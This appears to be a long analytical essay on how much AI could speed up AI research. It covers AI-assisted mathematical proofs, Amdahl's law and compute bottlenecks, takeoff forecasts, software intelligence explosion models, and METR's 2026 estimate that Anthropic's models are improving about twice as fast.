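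There is no obvious way to get those repeats with ordinary whole numbers, because the repeats depend on derivatives and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had found a simple case that combined two ideas, one of them new, and he steered the work towards a setting where similar tricks might succeed. Claude then proposed a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry a highly symmetrical function into a larger setting, with each lift serving as one repeat. The chain has about √X lifts for primes up to X, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that he had little mastery of much of the required mathematics, and that Claude was the expert there.

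By his timeline, the work took about six weeks, starting in early October. OpenAI's results also helped, because Alpöge recognised one of the arguments in them as a version of Stepanov's without the repeats.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes an original proof of about 17 million lines in 175,187 Lean files. Alpöge says that an ordinary written version took up more than 250,000 pages. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in 76,000 lines, a cut of 99.6% according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A more readable edition has 300,000 lines, which would still fill 6,000 pages at 50 lines a page. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

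For now, the proof seems to have needed more breadth and patience than any one mathematician has, and at least one new idea. That assessment could change if somebody finds a short version, which Alpöge expects to happen soon. The length of a first proof is a poor guide to how long a proof has to be. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow points out that people's first proofs were often messy too, such as that of the PCP theorem, a result about checking proofs for which Irit Dinur later found a much clearer argument. If the Riemann hypothesis has a 50-page proof, people will have missed something much easier to find than 17 million lines suggest.

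### The problems AI didn't solve

OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, according to Fortnow. If all 372 solved problems were among them, the AI was given more than 3,700 problems and failed on more than 3,300. People rarely publish failed attempts. Anthropic wrote about the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis because it produced something else of interest, and probably wouldn't have reported an attempt that produced nothing.

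This makes the successes a poor guide to what superintelligence would find in another field. Perhaps people missed about a tenth of the results within reach of a slightly better mathematician, or the other nine-tenths need much better AI or have no proof at all. One system's failure is also weak evidence about whether the next will succeed. Claude's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would have counted as a failure in August and a success in November.

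Experts still disagree about what AI will be able to prove. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but he still thinks settling P versus NP requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. After the proof about matrix multiplication, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

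Patel argues that what happened to mathematics will happen to AI research, and will matter more there. Mathematicians want to understand things, so inventing group theory was worth more to them than settling any number of obscure conjectures. AI companies want methods that make training cheaper or models better, and don't much mind if nobody can explain why they work. Patel adds that deep learning has needed little new theory in the last fifteen years. Working through thousands of small questions would therefore be enormously valuable in AI, though not in mathematics. AI is already good at this kind of work, because it is persistent and can connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel gives the transformer as an example of an idea that somebody could have put together sooner.

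The comparison is also weaker because mathematics and AI research have different aims. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of the most important results of the year in computer science, but an algorithm that helps only with more than 2^131,071 variables would be useless to an AI company. Many other mathematical breakthroughs also have no practical use. Companies pay for methods that work, so far more people have probably searched for them than ever tried to refute the hypothesis, and there may be fewer left to find.

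The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence so far that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields". Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. That's a good answer for improving an existing method, where the question is already clear. The inventors of the transformer also had a clear question, how to translate better. Ord's point is stronger for choosing what to work on. People chose the problems in all three cases above, and a mathematician at the University of Chicago suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge. If the next large gain in AI depends on noticing a question nobody has asked, the record in mathematics is weak evidence that AI would find it.

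Cindy Wu objected on social media that you have to define a measure of progress before you can improve on it, and that defining it is most of the work of building general AI. The measure has to capture something vague, such as good judgement, and remain accurate when a system is optimized to score well on it by any means. A proof checker largely avoids this problem, because a proof that passes almost always proves what it is supposed to.

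In reply, Patel pointed to prediction error and suggested other measures, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a system trained only on pre-1700 text can work out general relativity. Patel also argued that good methods are general, and gave reasoning models as another example, since researchers developed them on school mathematics and simple programming problems.

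Prediction error is the most convincing of these measures because researchers already use it every day. The others are easier to game or much slower to use. A company could train its system on thousands of video games until no new one was unfamiliar, and the test with text from before 1700 would require training a new network for every idea. Patel gives an example that weakens the argument from generality: GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do the job of Patel's video editor. Progress on tasks that are easy to measure has spread to other tasks, but unevenly.

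To test most ideas, AI researchers also have to train a network, while a mathematician only has to check the proof. One of Rubinstein's checks of the shortened Riemann proof used six checking programs and took five hours. A proof also holds for every case its theorem covers, whereas a result from a small network may not hold for a large one, as happened with the new optimizers.

Some parts of AI research are closer to mathematics. A computer can check the output of a program like FlashAttention and time it in seconds, so AI could search for such programs much as it searches for proofs. But the best training runs already reach about half of their chips' maximum speed, so faster programs could at most double the speed of training.

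## How far do compute and diminishing returns limit the gains?

Superintelligence could think much faster than people, but it would still have to wait for its experiments to finish. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the remaining time. If a share w of the time stays the same and the rest of the work goes k times as fast, then by Amdahl's law

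**speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / k)**

Suppose 30% of a research project's time is unavoidable waiting for experiments. AI that did everything else 30 times as fast would make the project 3.1 times as fast. AI that did everything else instantly would make it 3.3 times as fast, because the waiting would still take 30% of the original time.

Better research taste raises this ceiling by reducing the time spent waiting for experiments. If a superintelligence needed only a tenth as many experiments to make the same progress, the waiting would take 3% of the project's original time, and the ceiling would rise to a speedup of about 33 times. If the rest of the work also went 30 times as fast, the whole project would go about 19 times as fast.

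The two models of progress differ on how many experiments better research taste could save. If people routinely miss ideas that existing results already point to, a researcher with better taste could reach those ideas with few new experiments. In the steady-succession model, most of the information behind the next advance doesn't exist until somebody runs the experiment, so even excellent taste would save far fewer.

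The saving also depends on how often experiments fail today. If one in five leads to an improvement, perfect judgement about which to run would cut the number of experiments by a factor of five and raise the ceiling to about 17. To do better, a researcher would have to pick ideas that give larger improvements. At the scale of 2023, the transformer was worth more than fourteen improvements of 1.5 times each. If another idea that good is available, an AI that thought of it early could skip many experiments on small refinements.

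These figures assume that experiments run one after another. If a company runs ten at once and nine are useless, dropping the nine frees chips but saves no time, unless the company can spread the remaining experiment over the freed chips.

### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, took over all the work while compute kept growing at its usual rate.

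| Researcher | Speed-up over a shorter period | Speed-up over a longer period | Speed-up of experiments from designing them better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times (3 years of progress in 2) | 3 times (30 years in 10) | 1.15 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times (5 years in 1.5) | No estimate | Less than from fixing every bug, which would give 1.5–2 times |
| 3 | No estimate | 20 times (60 years in 3) | 2–4 times |
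| 4 | 10 times (3 years in 0.3) | 2.5–3.3 times (10 years in 3–4) | 2–5 times |
| 5 | 3 times (3 years in 1) | 5–10 times (10 years in 1–2) | 1.1–1.15 times |

Most of them thought the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said jobs were already queuing for compute, so extra thinking wouldn't help enormously.

They disagreed much more about taste. One said that choosing experiments almost perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", while another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so better selection could help a lot. Researchers 3 and 4, who expected the most from better design, also gave the two highest speed-ups. Amdahl's law would predict this pattern, though five people are too few to establish it.

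Researcher 4 expected progress to slow from ten times the usual pace to about three times, which is what would happen if AI quickly used up the easy gains. Researchers 1 and 5 expected progress to speed up over time. None of them was estimating the effect of superintelligence, because the imaginary workers were copies of ordinary employees with far more time to think.

### Can thinking replace compute?

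The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company minimizing the cost of a given output will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Adding researchers to a fixed amount of compute can raise output only up to a limit if σ is below one, but without limit if σ is one or more.

A common formula for the resulting research effort F, giving compute K and thinking L equal weight, is

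**F = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ**

When σ equals one, the formula becomes F = √(K × L). If K and L both start at one, the effect of Forethought's 900-fold increase in thinking depends heavily on σ.

| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with 900 times as much thinking | Ceiling with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 512 |
| 1 | 30 | None |
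| 2.58 | 298 | None |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same result as Amdahl's law with half the time spent waiting. At 0.9 the gain still has a ceiling, but one so high that it would hardly matter at first. So even if somebody proved that the elasticity is below one, we wouldn't know whether the gain from superintelligence was twofold or a hundredfold.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek balanced compute against employees. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If the lower relative price caused that increase, σ is about 2.58, which would make thinking a good replacement for compute.

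However, the companies' models also grew, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, which replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

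Neither estimate is very reliable, especially the second. There were only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance and puts training compute on both sides of the second equation. The problem with the first estimate is that companies bought more compute partly because larger models worked better, and would probably have bought a lot more even if the price had fallen less.

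The second version contains a useful way to think about taste, a number x that represents how well researchers can predict large-scale results from small experiments. If results carry over reliably from experiments a thousandth of the size, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one large one. Whitfill and Wu hold x fixed, but a superintelligence might be able to raise it.

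Some innovations work only at larger scales, which limits how far x can rise. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A superintelligence might work out from theory that such a method would succeed at a larger scale, but it couldn't learn this just by running small experiments more carefully.

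### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Jones divides research into many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and uses a parameter θ to represent how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest. At θ = −1, total output is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, as in Amdahl's law. An earlier study that Jones co-wrote estimated θ at about −1 for the median of hundreds of scientific and technical fields.

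Suppose that machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely good at what they already do. Removing a third of the time makes research 1.5 times as fast. The lab can also move its machine budget to the human tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5. Together, these gains make research at most 2.25 times as fast.

Automating more of the human tasks has a much larger effect. Under the same assumptions, the ceiling is

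**(⅔ × share of human tasks still left to people)^(−2)**

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Ceiling on the speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

In this model, AI has to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks before a tenfold gain is possible, however capable it is. The maximum gain then rises steeply as AI takes over more tasks, so a small gain from half-automated research is weak evidence that full automation would also give a small gain.

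The table overstates the gains for AI research because it treats every machine task, including experiments, as infinitely productive. If half of a company's research budget goes to experiments that AI can't improve, and AI does everything else infinitely well, the gain is at most fourfold. If AI also needs only a tenth as many experiments, the limit rises to 40-fold.

Jones expects superintelligence to speed up fields like pure mathematics and software design enormously, since almost all of the work is thinking, but to have less effect on drug development, where experiments take up much of the work. AI research involves both thinking and experiments. As evidence that bottlenecks are strong, Jones points out that a computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. But a superintelligence would also help economists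 choose better questions, which a computer that inverts matrices doesn't do, so the example is a better guide to the effect of narrow tools than to the effect of better researchers.

### Forecasts of very large speed-ups

The largest published multipliers come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the work behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It estimates how much four increasingly capable kinds of AI would speed up algorithmic progress. The last column converts these estimates into speedups of overall progress, assuming as before that algorithms account for half of that progress and that compute keeps growing.

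| Kind of AI | Speed-up of algorithms (a) | Overall multiplier (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the coding as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaper | 5 | 3 |
| Does all the research as well as the best human researcher, but faster and cheaper | 25 | 13 |
| Is vastly better than any human at AI research | 250 | 126 |
| Is vastly better than any human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | 1,000 |

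The figure of 25 allows for a shortage of compute. If everybody at a company thought 30 times as fast, they would have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thinking. Extrapolating from small surveys, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that progress per hour of thinking would fall to 22% of its usual rate, leaving a speed-up of about seven. They multiply this by three for 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making each worker as good as the company's best researcher. They then reduce the result because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots.

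They also listed the savings one by one and multiplied them, which gave 417 instead of 25, but they rejected that answer as too high. Similarly, the average estimate from Forethought's interviewees was about five times when they gave one overall figure, but 14 times when the interviewers multiplied their answers about separate savings. People may overestimate each saving, or forget that the savings overlap, as improvements in network design often do.

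The step from 25 to 250 depends almost entirely on taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everybody at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which 3.25 came from taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superintelligent researcher is two such steps beyond the best human, which makes the gain from taste 3.25², or about tenfold.

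Eight people's guesses are weak evidence even for how much human researchers differ, and nobody has observed the next two steps. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the gains show no sign of levelling off near the top of the human range, which makes some further gain likely. But if the best human's experiments already succeeded one time in five, avoiding failures could give at most a fivefold gain, so a tenfold gain would also require finding much better ideas to test. The figure of 250 therefore depends on something like the missed-breakthrough model.

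*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such large speed-ups require AI to accelerate practically every detail of the work. By Amdahl's law, a 2,000-fold speed-up is possible only if the part that AI can't accelerate takes up less than 72 seconds of a 40-hour week. For a 25-fold speed-up, that part could take up just over an hour and a half.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already replied to a similar objection. They argue that even if running experiments was half of the work at the start and got no faster, progress could more than double if AI chose much better experiments. The critic answered that AI research includes many other activities, such as cleaning data and designing tests, and that being excellent at one activity doesn't always make up for being slow at another.

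In the comments, the critic conceded that this point rested mainly on a misunderstanding. An AI that does all the research better than any human is, by definition, good at the other activities too. But building such an AI may take longer than the forecast allows. The concession also doesn't remove the limit from compute, because even the best researcher has to wait for experiments to run. One commenter made a similar point about pure mathematics: a billion fast copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians would surely speed it up more than a thousandfold, because mathematicians hardly need experiments.

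In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland released a revised model that separates research taste from coding. Faster coding helps less and less in this model as compute for experiments runs short, so most of the later acceleration comes from taste. On Lifland's median estimates, if only taste kept improving after full automation, each doubling of AI's effect on the pace of research would take 20% longer than the one before. In the earlier model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which Lifland based on how fast AI had moved through the human range at other skills.

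The doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations, and growing compute would speed them up further. But the revision shows how much the earlier result depended on a quantity nobody had measured. The revised estimate still assumes that taste will improve at about the same rate as skills that are much easier to test.

### When AI improves its own researchers

The calculations above mostly treat the AI researchers as fixed. But better algorithms would let a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers could then look for even better algorithms. If progress keeps accelerating this way without more hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

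Diminishing returns push in the other direction, because ideas tend to get harder to find. The returns to software research, r, combine the two effects. If S is the efficiency of AI software and E is all the research effort so far, both starting at one, then

**S = E^r**

Efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative effort. Cumulative effort therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency once, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before.

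Once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency also doubles the effort that the company can put in each day. Dividing the extra effort needed by the extra effort available gives

**time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)**

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant.

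This assumes that twice as many AI workers get twice as much done. In practice, they would duplicate some work and share the same compute. Forethought guesses that doubling the workforce would multiply the pace of progress by only 2^0.3, or about 1.23. If p is this exponent of 0.3, each doubling then takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before.

Forethought's middle estimates are that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, and that replacing human researchers with 900 times as much AI thinking would at first make the doublings eight times as fast. The first doubling would then take about 11 days. The table shows how long 20 doublings, a roughly million-fold improvement, would take from that starting speed if r never changed. At the recent pace, 20 doublings would take five years.

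| Returns (r) | Time for 20 doublings, if twice the workers do twice as much (p = 1) | Time for 20 doublings with p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 months | 5.5 months |
| 1 | 7.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.7 | 34 years | 20 months |

With the more realistic p of 0.3, it matters much less whether r is slightly above or slightly below one. If r is 0.7, progress slows down, but it starts so fast that five years' worth of software progress would still take less than two years. The initial speed-up matters at least as much. If it were two instead of eight, every time in the table would be four times as long.

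The need for experiments also limits the feedback. Forethought assumes σ is one, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If σ is below one, adding AI workers eventually stops increasing research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that explosive growth would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible because the same condition would let human researchers produce explosive growth without AI.

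Companies also need time to train each new system, but in the first row of the table, with p at one, the twentieth doubling would take little more than a day. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that progress can grow towards infinity in a finite time only if the time for one round of feedback shrinks towards zero. If every round took at least a week, that couldn't happen, though growth could still be faster than exponential for a while.

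Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, leaving fewer of those gains for making the AI better. But when Forethought included this tradeoff in its forecast, the overall result hardly changed. Some improvements, such as better instructions or tools for an existing model, also don't require a new large training run.

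### Is the feedback strong enough?

Forethought's central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought started from image recognition, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. It raised this figure to about four, partly because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. It then lowered the estimate to 1.2 to account for fixed compute and for diminishing returns as software approaches its limits.

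The final figure is close to the first only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. One adjustment cuts r by almost half because researchers would no longer have ever-larger computers for discovering new methods. That cut could be too small for language models, since much of the transformer's advantage appeared only at large scale.

Evidence from other kinds of software is mixed. Forethought cites a survey of algorithms, most of them unrelated to AI. Nearly half of the algorithm families showed practically no improvement on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter had at least doubled in efficiency each year on average. AI has so far improved at a pace like that of the faster group, but nobody knows how long that will last.

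From these estimates, Forethought gives about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of overall progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. It considers thirty years of progress in one year out of reach without a major new paradigm. These odds count only progress from software, so growth in compute would raise them. But the main version of the forecast ignores the easy gains that weaker AI would already have made before full automation, and accounting for those would lower the odds.

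Cunningham and colleagues examine today's feedback loop, in which people still do part of the research. They multiply the strengths of the links in the loop, such as how much research speeds up when AI improves and how much AI improves when research speeds up. If a 1% improvement leads, after one trip round the loop, to a further improvement of more than 1%, the acceleration sustains itself. On current data they conclude that it doesn't, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

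The writer Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. If so, a 1% improvement currently leads to a further 0.1–0.2%, then to a tenth to a fifth of that, and so on. In total, the feedback would increase the original gain by only about 11–25%.

That is good evidence that a runaway explosion isn't already under way. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because feedback could become much stronger as AI takes over the remaining human tasks, as it does in Jones's model. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers behind the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues call their estimates "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure about the link between AI capability and the speed of algorithmic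 progress, which is also the link that taste would affect most.

Other forecasters disagree mainly about r. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates imply an r of about four. According to their summary, the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think r is probably near or below one after accounting for experiments and data, and that a software explosion would end before making AI ten times as efficient. Forethought thinks an explosion would probably improve efficiency by at least several factors of ten.

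### Would a better kind of mind have the same returns?

These estimates of r come from data on human researchers, who grew in number but didn't become much more intelligent. To apply the results to superintelligence, Forethought converts each gain in ability into the number of extra workers that would be equally useful. It guesses that doubling the effective compute used to train a model is about as useful as doubling the workforce twice.

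This works only if enough ordinary workers could do what one better worker does. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest chess players in history, who would never play as well as the best chess programs even after billions of years of study. If some ideas in AI research are similarly out of reach for people, however long they work, then no number of human-level copies could match a superintelligence, and an r estimated from people would be too low.

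They try to allow for this in their own estimate that r is about four. They assume that getting from an AI as good as a company's median researcher to one better than its best would take people five years, on top of ten years of earlier work. Total effort would then grow by about 0.6 doublings, while the pace of research would grow fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives about four. If the step took ten years, r would be 2.3. The estimate therefore depends on a guess about how long a project that nobody has attempted would take.

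r could also be lower for a superintelligence. Human researchers had rapidly growing compute, and some of the progress that appears to come from their effort came from trying things at a larger scale. A chess program can also play millions of games against itself with very little compute, while an AI researcher needs far more to test a new training method for a large model.

If there are overlooked ideas, finding them would give a large, one-time gain for little effort. The history of language models suggested that such ideas could be worth about one to two and a half years of algorithmic progress. At Forethought's rate of one doubling in efficiency every three months, the upper end of that range is ten doublings, so finding all the ideas at once would make AI software about a thousand times as efficient.

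A company could then run about a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips. But the remaining ideas would be harder to find and compute would still be limited, so on Forethought's middle estimates, software progress after the jump would be only about 1.4 times as fast as before it. If r were 0.7, it would be less than half as fast.

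## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its research from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, but didn't try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI, mostly to analyse the data.

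Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that somebody can grade. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

### Where the figure of two comes from

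The public part of the evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of one that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into a single number. An index of this kind estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, choosing them so that the following formula fits the actual scores as well as possible:

**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (C − D)))**

Here k sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. With k at 1, one more unit of ability raises the score to 73%. If the model is already three units above the difficulty, one more unit raises its score only from 95% to 98%. Benchmarks that models have nearly mastered are therefore poor measures of how fast the models are improving, and models have nearly mastered more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks.

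In METR's main analysis, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval accounts only for error in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. The scale has no natural unit, so the same test results imply a smaller gain in ability if we assume the hardest benchmarks are closer together in difficulty.

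The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Anthropic may also have progressed slowly before late 2025, in which case part of the later acceleration was catching up.

Another possibility is that Anthropic made one big jump and then carried on at the old pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit this, with the jump at a model called Mythos. The unreleased models in METR's data make it much less plausible because they continue the faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a reader who redrew the graph, found that the data also fit quite well with both a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

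METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model in September 2024, well inside METR's baseline period, so the arrival of these models can't easily explain a further doubling that began a year later. The training method behind them may, however, have kept getting more productive.

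Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would have been the most useful evidence on whether better ideas or more labour caused the speed-up. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities.

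Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both estimates rely on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

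### What a doubling would mean for algorithms

If overall progress doubled while compute grew at its old rate, algorithms must have more than doubled their pace. Rearranging the formula for the overall multiplier M gives the speed-up of algorithms:

**a = 1 + (M − 1) / s**

where s is the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. With M = 2 and s = 0.5, a is 3. The last column of the table counts only the part due to AI, if METR's guess of 80% is right.

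| Overall multiplier (M) | Speed-up of algorithms if they supplied half of progress | Speed-up if they supplied two thirds | Part due to AI, if they supplied half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.2 |

The calculation assumes that "algorithms" includes better data and better training after the initial text-prediction stage, since those also raise benchmark scores. It also assumes that a point on AECI represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down, and that the gains from algorithms are separate from the gains from compute. That last assumption fails if Anthropic's newer methods are scale-dependent, like the transformer, because some of the apparent speed-up of algorithms would then have come from compute.

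Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, makes a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and gets a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times for algorithms. She then works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. If labour and compute matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of one, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast without extra compute takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Cotra raises this to about ten because the faster pace has already used up some of the easier ideas.

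A threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress would rule out some severe compute bottlenecks. With an elasticity of 0.5, more thinking could at most double research effort. With an elasticity of 0.9, about ten and a half times as much thinking could have tripled the pace of algorithmic progress. But if the overall speed-up was 1.4 times, algorithmic progress sped up by only 1.8 times, which is possible even with an elasticity of 0.5.

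Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence against strong bottlenecks but thinks compute could still become a limit a bit later. He raised his estimate of how much labour AI adds more than his estimate of how much that labour achieves. This seems right, since a shortage of compute that barely matters with ten times as much labour could matter a lot with a thousand times as much.

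### What the company measurements measure

Companies publish figures much higher than a twofold speedup, but mostly for parts of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI took over much of the coding. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

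Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The gain depends on how much research benefits from extra code. Suppose research output is proportional to the amount of useful code raised to a power α, with everything else fixed. If α is a third, eight times as much code doubles output. If α is a tenth, output rises by only 23%. And if half the new code is useless, even an α of a third multiplies output by only about 1.6.

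In October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Under Cotra's assumptions, a speedup that large would make algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast and AI as a whole about 2.2 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Employees voted with emoji, and it's hard to judge how long a task would have taken without help. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

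People may also mean different things by a speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as AI being as useful as letting every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author doubted that Anthropic had met this demanding standard with Mythos. An engineer who writes a program in a quarter of the time may honestly report a fourfold gain that falls far short of it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and objected to its small sample, wording and coarse answer options.

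Other company tests come closer to measuring research ability. In one, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*, the code ran at about three times its original speed in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. The models have improved quickly at this task, but real training runs can't speed up by anything like 52 times, because the best ones already use about half of their chips' maximum speed.

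The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports another experiment, in which a team of Claude agents recovered 97% of the performance gap on a research task, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people working 40 hours each, and used about $18,000 worth of compute. The agents may have done better by trying more things rather than by having ideas the humans couldn't have had.

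Anthropic has also tested something like research taste by comparing Claude's choice of the next step with the researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is a quick improvement in the skill that matters most for the missed-breakthrough model. But a test of agreement with researchers wouldn't detect ideas that they overlook. To detect those, somebody would have to run both choices and compare the results.

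Revenue is a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks or polls. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth does.

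### Improvements that AI has found

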